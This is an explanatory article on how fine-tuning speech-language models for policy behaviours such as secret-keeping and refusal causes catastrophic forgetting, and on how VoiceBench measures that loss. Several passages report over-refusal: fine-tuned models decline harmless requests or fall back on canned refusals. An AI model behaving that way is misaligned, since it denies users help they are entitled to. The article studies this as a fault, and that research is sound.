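# Catastrophic forgetting when speech-language models are fine-tuned for a new behaviour, and how voice-chat benchmarks detect it

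## What is a speech-language model, and what does it mean for one to forget?

A speech-language model is a language model that takes spoken audio as input and answers in text or speech. It works directly on the sound, whereas older voice assistants first transcribed the speech and gave a text model only the transcript, which lost information about the speaker's voice, mood and surroundings. Catastrophic forgetting happens when further training causes a model to lose an ability it already had. For example, if a developer trains a finished speech-language model to keep one family member's secrets from another, the model may learn the rule but become worse at recognising speech or answering ordinary questions.

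The idea of forgetting is much older than these models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums that involve adding one, then on sums that involve adding two, and found that the second round of training had erased what the network learned in the first. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* credits them and Roger Ratcliff with bringing the problem to researchers' attention. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), forgetting in current language models can harm robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour as well as accuracy on particular tasks.

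Papers call these models audio LLMs, large audio-language models, or spoken language models (SLMs). Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* that the term "spoken language model" has not been standardised. Some SLMs are trained on audio alone. The models discussed here were all built from a text language model, so they can lose its text abilities as well as their speech abilities.

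### One request, from sound to answer

Suppose someone takes four seconds to ask Kimi-Audio, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "What time is my appointment tomorrow?" *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how the model processes such a question.

The recording goes first to the audio encoder, a network that turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers). Kimi-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and produces 50 vectors for each second of audio. The request therefore becomes 200 vectors, which carry fine acoustic detail as well as the words.

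At 50 vectors a second, the encoder turns a four-second sentence into 200 vectors, while a language model would need only a handful of tokens for the same sentence in writing. The adaptor, a small layer between the encoder and the language model, cuts the rate to 12.5 a second, which leaves 50 vectors. Kimi-Audio also has a second Whisper-based component, which matches each 80-millisecond slice of sound to an entry in a fixed codebook. The model adds the vector for that entry to the adaptor's output. With or without this addition, the resulting vectors have the same form as those for written words.

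The backbone, which is the language model itself, takes these 50 vectors together with its standing instructions and the conversation so far, and predicts its answer one token at a time. Its upper layers split into one branch that produces text and another that produces audio tokens, which a separate component converts into a voice. Moonshot initialized the shared lower layers and the text branch with weights from Qwen2.5 7B, a text model by Alibaba, and the audio branch with random weights.

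Arora and colleagues write the general scheme, for a model that answers in text, as

$$t' = \mathrm{Seq}\big(\mathrm{Adp}(\mathrm{Enc}(X^{\mathrm{speech}})),\ \mathrm{Emb}(X^{\mathrm{text}})\big)$$

The symbols are slightly changed from the source. Enc is the encoder, Adp the adaptor, Seq the backbone, Emb the table that turns written tokens into vectors, and t′ the next token of the answer. The model appends t′ to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

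Other systems use a similar design with different numbers. Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-Omni samples sound 16,000 times a second, measures the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and produces roughly one vector per 40 milliseconds, or 100 for the same request (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). Its backbone, the "Thinker", writes the text, and a second network, the "Talker", speaks it. Qwen3.5-Omni keeps that design, but its encoder produces only 6.25 vectors a second (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026).

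The backbone receives the user's speech as vectors from an encoder, and it can process them correctly only if they resemble those it was trained on. So if a fine-tuned assistant starts giving bad answers, the backbone might be damaged, or it might be intact but receiving vectors that have shifted because the encoder changed.

### How a text model learns to take speech

Speech adaptation is the training that turns a text language model into a speech-language model. Moonshot trained Kimi-Audio on 585 billion audio tokens and the same number of text tokens. It froze the Whisper encoder, keeping its weights fixed, for about the first fifth of this training, then trained it along with the rest of the model. Alibaba's Qwen Team froze the language model while training the adaptor and then the encoder, then trained everything together. It also kept plain text in the training data, which it calls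 essential for maintaining and improving language proficiency.

Those are large industrial training runs, and many projects freeze far more of the model. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the speech encoder and the language model stay fixed while the adaptor learns to translate between them. According to Arora and colleagues, developers usually keep the encoder fixed after its own pre-training, and they train the adaptor from scratch, sometimes together with the backbone.

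Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards (Moonshot used about 300,000 hours of audio for it), and developers can repeat it whenever they want a new behaviour. It needs example inputs paired with the desired answers. An input might be a recording in which a stranger asks about the owner's appointment, and the desired answer "I can't share that." Training lowers the next-token loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

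where x is the input, y the desired answer, y_t its t-th token, and θ the weights that training may change. For each token of the desired answer, the model computes a probability from the recording and the answer up to that point. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The training program then nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the total, and moves on to the next batch.

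The sum includes only the examples in the data set. If these are all dialogues about secrets, a model can get worse at recognising Chinese speech without any penalty, as long as its answers about secrets improve.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. A cheaper alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the original model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

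$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

Here x and h are the layer's input and output, r is the rank, which the developer sets to a small number, and α is a constant that scales the addition. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 32 means 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 64 times fewer. After training, the developer can add the scaled product BA to W₀, so the model runs as fast as it did before.

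A model fine-tuned with LoRA can lose its original abilities even though its original weights stay fixed, because the layer's output depends on the sum W₀ + (α/r)BA. LoRA limits the rank of the added part, but not its size.

### Policy behaviours

A policy behaviour is a rule about what the model should say, withhold or refuse, and to whom. It differs from a skill like transcription because the model can usually already produce the forbidden answer, and training has to teach it when not to.

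The best example of why speech matters is keeping one speaker's secret from another. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses spoken dialogues in which one person tells an assistant something private and adds a request such as "Let's keep this between us." When a voice later asks about it, the assistant should answer only if the voice belongs to the person who confided. The question can be word for word the same whoever asks it, so a transcript alone doesn't show which response is right. In the hardest version, nobody asks for secrecy, and the model has to work out that a remark about upcoming medical results is private.

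Bystanders pose a related problem, since a phone in a café also picks up conversation at the next table. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a recording with a main speaker and a background speaker, then asks about the background speaker, for instance which session number they mentioned. Under ordinary instructions, the right answer is "003". When the instructions limit the model to the main speaker, the right answer is some form of "I don't know", even though the number is just as audible.

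Another familiar behaviour is refusing harmful requests, in this case spoken ones. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful question with a harmless one in nearly the same words. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to teach a dog to kill cats but should explain how to teach a dog to befriend them.

The three teams changed different parts of their models, which affects where to look for damage. For the secrets, Wang and colleagues updated Kimi-Audio's audio encoder and adaptor. Zhan and colleagues put LoRA matrices of rank 32 on the backbone and froze everything else. Yang and colleagues also used LoRA on the backbone and froze the encoder. Updating the encoder changes the vectors the backbone receives for every sound, including sounds unrelated to the secrets. Training only the backbone leaves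 those vectors unchanged, so any harm must come from how the model processes them.

### What counts as forgetting

The definition used from here on is a subtraction. Take a task j that is absent from the new training, test the model on it before and after, and compute

$$F_j = S_j^{\text{before}} - S_j^{\text{after}}$$

where S is a score for which higher is better. (For an error rate, swap the two terms.) A positive F is forgetting. A negative one means that the new training happened to help. The condition that the task be absent from the training matters because a model that practises speech recognition alongside its new rule may hold its score through fresh learning. That is a good outcome, but it says little about what would have survived without the practice.

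This is a simplified form of a measure from *continual learning*, the study of models that learn one task after another. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) proposed a version whose first term is the best score the model has ever reached on the task. When there is only one round of new training, the score just before it is the natural substitute.

A plain difference hides how much there was to lose. Falling from 80 to 72 and falling from 20 to 12 are both losses of 8 points, yet the first model has lost a tenth of its score and the second two fifths. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) criticises the simple subtraction for this sort of reason, and *InsCL* (2024), a study of text models, divides by the starting point:

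$$F_j^{\text{rel}} = \frac{S_j^{\text{before}} - S_j^{\text{after}}}{S_j^{\text{before}}} \times 100\%$$

The relative change can also mislead by making a small difference look large. When a word error rate (the share of words a transcript gets wrong) goes from 2% to 3%, it has risen by half, but that is one extra mistake per hundred words. It's best to have both the relative and the absolute change.

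When forgetting is measured also matters. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three speech recognisers built on language models to handle Chinese dialects, testing them on standard Mandarin during training. At a moderate learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the weights), errors rose sharply within the first few updates in all three. Two of the models then recovered quickly and learned the dialects, but their Mandarin settled at a worse level than before training. Here, "forgetting" means only that lasting loss. At a learning rate ten times lower, one of the models learned the dialects while its Mandarin hardly changed, so learning doesn't always cause forgetting.

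Several other things can go wrong in the same training run and are easy to confuse with forgetting. One is that the model never learns the new behaviour. *Riemannian Walk* calls this *intransigence*, and it often trades off against forgetting. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) shows this trade-off in a speech recogniser. Training only the decoder, which writes the text, left the English word error rate at 18.27%, but the model still got 34.68% of characters wrong in Lelepa, the language it was meant to learn. Training only the encoder lowered the Lelepa error rate to 29.87% but raised the English one to 31.26%. A test of English alone would favour the first model, even though it learned Lelepa less well.

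Over-refusal is harder to separate from forgetting. A model that has learned to decline dangerous requests may also decline the question about befriending cats, because it applies the new rule too broadly. Its score on harmless questions drops, and the subtraction above counts this as forgetting, although the model may have lost no knowledge. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues on general grounds that forgetting is a loss of information in the learner, distinct from measurable success on a task. That seems right, so the score is evidence about forgetting that needs to be checked against the answers themselves. Apologies in place of answers point to over-refusal, unlike garbled transcripts. *InsCL* did this kind of sorting for text models and found that on programming and reading-comprehension tasks, more than 80% of the forgotten cases were answers no longer related to the instruction.

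The last confusion is over which round of training caused the loss. A speech-language model has usually been through at least two since it was a text model, and speech adaptation can do damage of its own. *SSR* (Tan, Inaguma and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early trials, fine-tuning a text model directly on speech undermined its existing abilities. It therefore trains the connector (its adaptor) first, with the language model frozen, and then the language model, with the connector frozen. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) measures the loss from speech adaptation by comparing speech-language models with the text models they came from, and finds that most of the speech versions follow instructions markedly worse. Its forgetting rate is the relative formula with the sign reversed, so a loss is negative.

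Comparing a speech-language model with its original text model doesn't isolate the effect of a later round of training. Suppose the text model scores 90 on following instructions, its speech version scores 60, and the same speech version scores 57 after learning to keep secrets. Speech adaptation lowered the score by 30 points, and the secret-keeping training lowered it by 3. The baseline for a policy behaviour should therefore be the speech-language model immediately before that training.

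## Why does training on one behaviour weaken others?

The fine-tuning loss measures performance only on the new examples, so nothing in the training prevents the model from forgetting other behaviours. That doesn't yet explain why the side effects are usually harmful, when one might expect improvements to be as common as harms.

The reason is that earlier training has already brought the old loss close to a minimum, so there is little left to gain and a lot to lose. Write θ for the weights before fine-tuning, d for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L_old for the loss on the old tasks. For a small d,

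$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + d) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

The middle term on the right is the slope of the old loss multiplied by the move. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum the slope is zero, which leaves

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + d) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|d\|^2\,\kappa(d)$$

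*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) derived the first form for networks that learn one task after another. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies text models, gives the second. The second form splits the damage into the squared distance moved, ‖d‖², and the curvature along the direction of the move, κ(d). Around a minimum the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, so κ(d) is never negative. To this approximation, every change either harms the old tasks or has no effect on them.

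### A model with two weights

Suppose a model outputs w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a loss of half the squared error and weights that start at (1, 0). The old example has input (1, 1) and target 1, which the model gets right. The new example has input (1, 0) and target 0, but the model outputs 1.

Let x₁ be 1 when someone asks about the owner's appointment, and x₂ be 1 when the voice is the owner's. An output of 1 means the model answers, and 0 means it withholds the information. So the model initially answers anyone who asks, and the new training data contains only strangers' voices.

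The gradient of the new loss is (w·x)x, which equals (w₁, 0). Its second component is zero because x₂ is zero for strangers. Training therefore shrinks w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged, ending at (0, 0). Strangers no longer get an answer, as intended, but the output for the owner has also fallen from 1 to 0, which raises the old loss by 0.5. The formula gives the same increase because H is a two-by-two matrix of ones, d is (−1, 0), and half of dᵀHd is 0.5.

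The model has enough capacity for both examples, since weights of (0, 1) would satisfy both. Reaching them requires d = (−1, 1), which is a longer move than the one training made, but dᵀHd is zero, so the old loss wouldn't rise. Training on strangers alone never finds this solution because increasing w₂ doesn't reduce the loss on their examples. Adding the owner's example to the training data would be enough to find it.

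The toy model also shows why a little fine-tuning can improve the new behaviour with little forgetting. Over the first tenth of the move, from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0), the new loss falls by 0.095 and the old loss rises by only 0.005. Over the last tenth, the new loss falls by only 0.005 and the old loss rises by 0.095.

### How well the formula fits real networks

The experiments that test curvature directly used image and text models. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small image networks on two tasks in a row, sometimes with settings that favour flat minima, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Forgetting of the first task was 1.61 on their measure when they used these settings for both tasks, and 19.37 when they used them for neither. It was 4.77 when they used them only for the first task and 12.45 when they used them only for the second. The shape of the minimum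 reached on the first task seems to have mattered more than how the networks were trained on the second.

Watts and colleagues pretrained small text models to reach a flatter minimum, using a method that lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights instead of at the weights themselves. They then fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code. Its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a model pretrained in the standard way and fine-tuned to the same loss on the code. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same argument to safety training in text models. Of the safety tasks it compares, the one that models forgot least also had low curvature.

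Applying this to speech-language models is an inference, and one reason for caution is that the formula only holds for small changes. In the Chinese dialect experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times their lowest. All three speech recognisers broke down within a few updates and never regained their original accuracy. The team then built hybrids that combined layers from the original and damaged models, but found no consistent group of original layers that restored recognition. The formula can't be expected to describe changes this large.

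The second reason is that a speech-language model may not be at a minimum of the loss on every old task. Kimi-Audio's backbone began as a text model, and speech adaptation has since changed its weights. The slope term for text-only tasks may therefore be nonzero. It can have either sign, which is one way new training could improve an old ability.

Still, one result from the dialect study is consistent with damage building up as the weights move. To test whether the early crash in accuracy caused the lasting loss of Mandarin, Wang and colleagues guided the first updates of two of the models along a gentler path that avoided the crash. The models still learned the dialects, and their Mandarin still drifted towards the same degraded level.

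### Damage in the encoder, the adaptor and the backbone

Drift in the encoder or adaptor could harm anything the model does with sound, while drift in the backbone should harm knowledge, instruction-following and style, whether the user speaks or types. Experiments on speech models only partly support this division.

Some of the forgetting seems to come from changes to the encoder. In *VoxPrivacy*, a version of Kimi-Audio got worse at transcription and at recognising emotions and vocal sounds after its encoder and adaptor were trained only on examples involving secrets (Wang and colleagues). In the Lelepa experiments, performance in English fell far more when the encoder was trained than when the decoder was trained (*Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*).

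*LLaSO* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. Its model joins a Whisper encoder to a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone, and its developers ran the same 20-task training with the encoder frozen and with it trainable. Training the encoder raised the word error rate from 8% to 14% and lowered accuracy at judging whether two voices belong to the same speaker from 32% to 16%. But it also raised accuracy at identifying the source of an instrument's sound from 60% to 77%, and improved answers to fully spoken questions from 1.93 to 2.19 on a five-point scale. Training the encoder evidently improved some abilities at the expense of others, and transcription got worse even though it was one of the 20 tasks.

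The change in the encoder needn't be large. *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026) compares a speech encoder's layers before and after ordinary fine-tuning, using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 for matching representations. The scores were between 0.92 and 0.99, which the paper calls mild drift. However, the score ignores rotations. If fine-tuning rotated all the vectors together, it would still be 1, but a backbone trained on the original vectors could fail completely. *Speech-FT* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a speech encoder for one task often weakens it on others. Its remedy limits the drift in the encoder's representations and then blends the old weights with the new. This preserved the other tasks better than methods that only restrict how far the weights move. That result agrees with the toy model, where the larger weight change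 was the harmless one.

A fault in the backbone can also look like a fault in the encoder, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues froze the encoder and adaptor in their dialect study, but Mandarin transcription still got worse in most runs because the backbone writes the transcript. A higher word error rate therefore does not prove that the encoder is damaged. *Wav2Prompt* (2024) argues that speech vectors learned for one task may not work under another prompt, and reports that a model trained for speech recognition had trouble when instructed to translate instead. That looks like a failure to follow instructions, but the cause may lie in the vectors that the backbone receives.

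Typed questions offer a partial check on whether the backbone has changed. Text doesn't pass through the encoder or the adaptor, so training only those two parts cannot change the answers to typed questions. If those answers get worse, the backbone must have changed.

### What speech training changes inside the backbone

The most detailed study of a backbone looks at speech adaptation rather than training for a policy behaviour. In *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built versions of LLaMA-Omni with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. LLaMA-Omni connects a speech encoder and adaptor to a Llama text model. They examined which weights matter for text before and after speech training.

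They define the importance of a weight θᵢ as the change in loss when that weight is set to zero:

$$I_i = \left|L(D,\theta) - L(D,\theta \mid \theta_i = 0)\right| \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|$$

D is a set of examples. The exact version would require a separate test for each of billions of weights, so the approximation on the right replaces it. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −θᵢ, and multiplying the slope by that change gives a rough estimate of the effect. The gradient provides the slopes for all the weights at once.

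To check the estimate, they switched off 3% of the weights and measured perplexity on 500 held-out examples. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. On typed input, the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.19 without the least important 3%, to 5.47 without a random 3%, and to about 260,000 without the most important 3%. The last result is worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The smaller model and spoken input gave similar results.

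The measure clearly finds weights that are essential to the model. It doesn't directly show which weights are sensitive to a small change, which is what the curvature formula concerns. Changing an essential weight slightly may have little effect.

The important weights were clustered in certain rows and columns of each matrix, and speech training changed how they were distributed across the layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, importance for text peaked in the later middle layers before training. After training, it peaked in much earlier layers and then declined sharply. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the distribution kept its general shape, but importance fell in every layer. Wang and colleagues propose that this shift is the main reason speech training weakens text ability.

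They tested two remedies. One gives each layer its own learning rate, multiplied by

$$lr(i) = 1 - \lambda\,\frac{I_{\text{layer}}(i) - \min I_{\text{layer}}}{\max I_{\text{layer}} - \min I_{\text{layer}}}$$

where I_layer(i) is the total importance of layer i in the original text model. With λ set to 0.4, the least important layer learns at the full rate and the most important one at 60% of it. The other remedy is LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, with rank 8 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, on two question sets that exist in both typed and spoken form.

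| Model and training | Llama Questions, typed | Llama Questions, spoken | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, text model only | 74.0 | – | 44.5 | – |
| 1B, full fine-tuning | 73.3 | 66.7 | 42.1 | 29.1 |
| 1B, layer-wise rates | 73.7 | 68.3 | 43.8 | 30.2 |
| 1B, LoRA | 73.7 | 70.3 | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| 8B, text model only | 84.7 | – | 58.7 | – |
| 8B, full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
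| 8B, layer-wise rates | 81.3 | 73.3 | 57.6 | 39.6 |
| 8B, LoRA | 81.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 42.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 4.7 points on the typed Llama Questions and 3.0 on the typed Web Questions. Layer-wise learning rates recovered 1.3 and 1.9 of those points, and LoRA recovered 1.0 on each, so much of the text loss remained. LoRA did better on spoken questions, scoring 42.9% on Web Questions compared with 38.7% for full fine-tuning.

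Some of these differences are tiny. Llama Questions has only 300 items, so one percentage point is three questions, and the 1-billion-parameter model answered only two fewer correctly after fine-tuning. The Web Questions and spoken results are more reliable. LoRA's benefit depended on its rank. At rank 24, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% and 54.7% on the typed questions, slightly below full fine-tuning on both.

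It is less certain that the shift in importance causes the loss. Both remedies kept the distribution of importance close to the original, as the explanation predicts, but they also restrict the weight changes, which could preserve the distribution and the text ability separately. The study doesn't include a run with the same lower learning rate in every layer, which would have helped to separate these explanations. It also tests only question answering, so it can't show whether instruction-following or style suffers in the same way. A later round of training, such as one on secrets, could plausibly shift importance like this, but that is an extrapolation.

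### How narrow answers spread to other requests

Policy data tends to have repetitive answers. The desired reply to hundreds of questions about secrets may be some version of "I can't share that", and a model can learn the reply without learning when to use it.

*SALMONN*, an early speech-language model, showed this effect with transcripts. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *SALMONN*, trained it on about 2.3 million examples, many of them with short, predictable answers. It then often ignored instructions that it hadn't seen in training and did a familiar task instead, for instance describing a sound when the user had asked for a story. They explain this with Bayes' rule. For a recording X, an instruction I and an answer Y,

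$$P(Y \mid X, I) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)\;P(I \mid Y, X)}{P(I \mid X)}$$

P(Y | X) is the probability the model assigns to an answer given the recording but not the instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has pushed this to 99% for a transcript and 1% for a story, and that the instruction "tell a story" fits the story 20 times better than the transcript. The odds are then 99 to 20 in favour of the transcript, so the model still transcribes about five times out of six. If the starting probabilities were 70% and 30%, the same instruction would produce a story about nine times out of ten.

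To remedy the forgetting, Tang and colleagues trained the model for only 12 more steps, each on a single story about an audio clip. It then followed the instruction on 98% of spoken questions, up from 29%, and answered 41% correctly, up from 19%. Its word error rate on a standard set of clean recordings stayed at 2.1%. Training on long transcripts or on stories without audio didn't help, so the model seems to have needed training on varied responses to audio.

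Tang and colleagues also restored storytelling without further training by halving the strength of the LoRA addition, although this made the model worse at the tasks it had been trained on. The ability must still have been there, since the original backbone weights had never changed. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) similarly attributes some apparent forgetting in text models to losing the link between a task and the knowledge it needs, rather than losing the knowledge itself.

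Narrow data had similar effects in later speech models. *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following Track* (2025) describes a model trained on spoken questions whose answers were all phrases copied from the source text. The model learned to answer questions by transcribing the relevant passage. When an answer needed two separate phrases, it tended to transcribe everything between them as well. The developers had a text model rewrite the answers.

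*ISA-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing the worry about policy training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an Alibaba speech-language model, to handle differently worded instructions and output formats. It followed the new instructions much better, but in some cases it could only produce a few replies like those in its training data. After separate training on requests that combine several tasks, it sometimes refused to answer. The training tasks included transcription and emotion recognition, so evasive answers can apparently arise without a data set full of refusals. Li and colleagues give no counts, so it isn't clear how common this was.

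More varied data reduces the problem but may not remove it. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to describe many different voices in the same few ways. Using the full training set and about 300 differently worded prompts per task made the descriptions richer, but the models still tended to do this.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026), a study of text models, suggests that some of this forgetting happens in the backbone's output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. At each position in a desired answer, the next-token loss raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others, so the score of a token that never appears in the desired answers is only ever lowered. The study froze one group of weights at a time while models learned new material, mainly Korean,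 and traced the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens missing from the new data. Freezing those embeddings reduced forgetting without slowing the learning, except in one run where the model had collapsed altogether. Freezing the same tokens' input embeddings changed forgetting by at most 1.5%.

Changes to the output embeddings can't fully explain forgetting in speech models. The LoRA runs on LLaMA-Omni and *SALMONN*'s training both left these embeddings fixed, yet LLaMA-Omni's text ability fell and SALMONN's answers narrowed. In such cases, the bias towards familiar replies must come from the vectors that reach the output layer. A model trained to keep secrets is likely to start refusing in response to some cue common in its training data, such as a question about another person, even when the answer is harmless.

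## What does VoiceBench test, and how large must a drop be to count?

VoiceBench is a collection of 6,783 short spoken requests with rules for scoring the answers. Developers mostly use it to compare voice assistants, but they can also measure forgetting by running it before and after a round of training. For example, *Motion-Omni* (2026) describes a model that produces speech and body movement together, and reports VoiceBench scores as part of a check that the model has kept its abilities.

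Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *VoiceBench* that word error rate is a poor guide to how well an assistant answers. Qwen2-Audio gets 1.6% of words wrong on a standard set of clean recordings, slightly better than Whisper's 1.8%. But Qwen2-Audio scores 55.3 out of 100 on VoiceBench, while a pipeline that passes Whisper's transcript to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 76.8. VoiceBench scores only the text of an answer, even if the model can speak, and treats each request separately.

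### The eight subsets

| Subset | What it tests | Items | Speech | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests | 636 | Synthetic | LLM judge, 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | Open-ended questions | 200 | Recorded | LLM judge, 1 to 5 |
| SD-QA | Short factual questions | 553 | Recorded | Average of two automatic checks against a reference answer |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science, four options | 455 | Synthetic | Program looks for the right letter |
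| MMSU | Twelve subject areas, from law to physics, four options | 3,074 | Synthetic | Program looks for the right letter |
| BBH | Short reasoning puzzles | 1,000 | Recorded | Share of correct answers |
| IFEval | Instructions about the form of the answer | 345 | Synthetic | Program checks each instruction |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests, which the model should refuse | 520 | Synthetic | Program looks for refusal phrases |

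Chen and colleagues adapted existing text and speech data sets, leaving out requests that are hard to say aloud, such as those containing web addresses. Google's text-to-speech system generated the audio for most of the remaining items. Paid workers recorded the BBH puzzles, and volunteers recorded the CommonEval questions on their own devices. Human recordings make up only about a quarter of the items.

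The 2024 preprint of *VoiceBench* has seven subsets and 5,783 items, and doesn't include BBH. According to janhq's *VoiceBench*, an early-2025 copy of the code repository, the developers had already added OpenBookQA in October 2024 and MMSU in November. Many recent results also include WildVoice, a set of 1,000 requests with ratings from 1 to 5, which isn't among the journal version's eight subsets. The MMSU in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* is a different benchmark from the VoiceBench subset of the same name.

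### How an answer becomes a score

Chen and colleagues give "What's the placebo phenomenon?" as an example of an open-ended question. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini acts as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It receives the written question, the answer and a description of each grade, and returns only a number. A short, accurate explanation should get a 5. The same explanation padded with unnecessary detail might get a 3, because the description of a 3 includes answers that are mostly accurate but not concise. "I can't share that" should get a 1.

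IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. One item asks for a cover letter to a coffee shop in the form of a poem, with at least five passages highlighted by asterisks. The program counts the highlighted passages and accepts any answer with at least five, regardless of the poem's quality. Because some requests contain several checkable instructions, IFEval calculates both the share of requests with every instruction met and the share of individual instructions met. Each share has a strict version and a loose version that allows things like an introductory line, and VoiceBench averages the four results.

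SD-QA's score is harder to interpret because its two checks can disagree. One uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answer matches the reference, and the other uses PANDA, a separate automatic method for the same job. In the preprint, a pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o scored 91.0% by the first check and 60.6% by the second. The pipeline with the small Llama model scored 68.5% and 72.3%, so it ranked higher than the GPT-4o pipeline under PANDA. A change in SD-QA after fine-tuning may therefore reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers. Results that use only one check also aren't comparable with the average of the two. For example, *LFG 3*, an independent developer's model card, labels its SD-QA score of 78.1 as a GPT majority.

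The overall score is a plain average of the subsets, after multiplying the two judged ratings by 20 to put them on a 100-point scale:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{1}{8}\left(20a + 20c + \sum_{k=1}^{6} s_k\right)$$

Here a and c are the mean ratings on AlpacaEval and CommonEval, and the s_k are the percentages on the other six subsets. The Llama pipeline's ratings of 4.53 and 4.04 become 90.6 and 80.8, and averaging them with its six percentages gives the published 76.8.

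The overall score gives its eight subsets equal weight, so one CommonEval question counts as much as 15 MMSU questions. A loss of 8 points on a single subset lowers the overall score by only 1, so a serious loss in one ability can be hard to see in the average. The overall score also can't fall to zero, because the lowest rating on the two judged subsets is 1, which becomes 20 points. A model that refused every request would get 20 on both of those subsets and 100 on AdvBench, for an overall score of at least 17.5.

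The average also depends on which subsets are included. LLaMA-Omni averages 37.5 on the preprint's seven subsets, 39.0 on the journal's eight and 41.1 with WildVoice included, a rise of 3.6 points with no change to the model. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) warns that its overall figure averages only the parts it scored and may not match the official total. An old baseline can be unreliable even for a single subset. The preprint gives the Llama pipeline 81.5% on spoken OpenBookQA and 72.5% on the typed version, and the journal reverses the two figures. The safest comparison is between scores from before and after training that the same team produced with the same code and subsets.

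### Typed requests, accents and noise

VoiceBench can also present its requests as text. LLaMA-Omni scores 72.6 on typed requests and 39.0 on spoken ones, and it refuses 98% of harmful requests when typed but only 11% when spoken. Running both versions before and after fine-tuning would help show whether the backbone has changed.

A further group of tests measures how well assistants cope with less convenient speech. Chen and colleagues varied the speed, volume and pitch of synthetic voices, and imitated speakers aged 20 to 80. They also added echo and white noise, reduced the audio quality, and cut off the loudest parts of the signal. For accents, they used SD-QA recordings from 11 regions, including Kenya, Ireland and the Philippines. (The main SD-QA score uses only the American recordings.)

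To test changes in wording, VoiceBench used GPT-4o to rewrite requests with the slips people make when talking. The average rating of six systems fell from 3.74 on clean requests to 3.64 with grammatical errors, 3.27 when speakers corrected themselves mid-sentence, and 2.98 with mispronunciations. Most of these tests use a 199-item version of AlpacaEval, which is easy to confuse with the full 636-item set.

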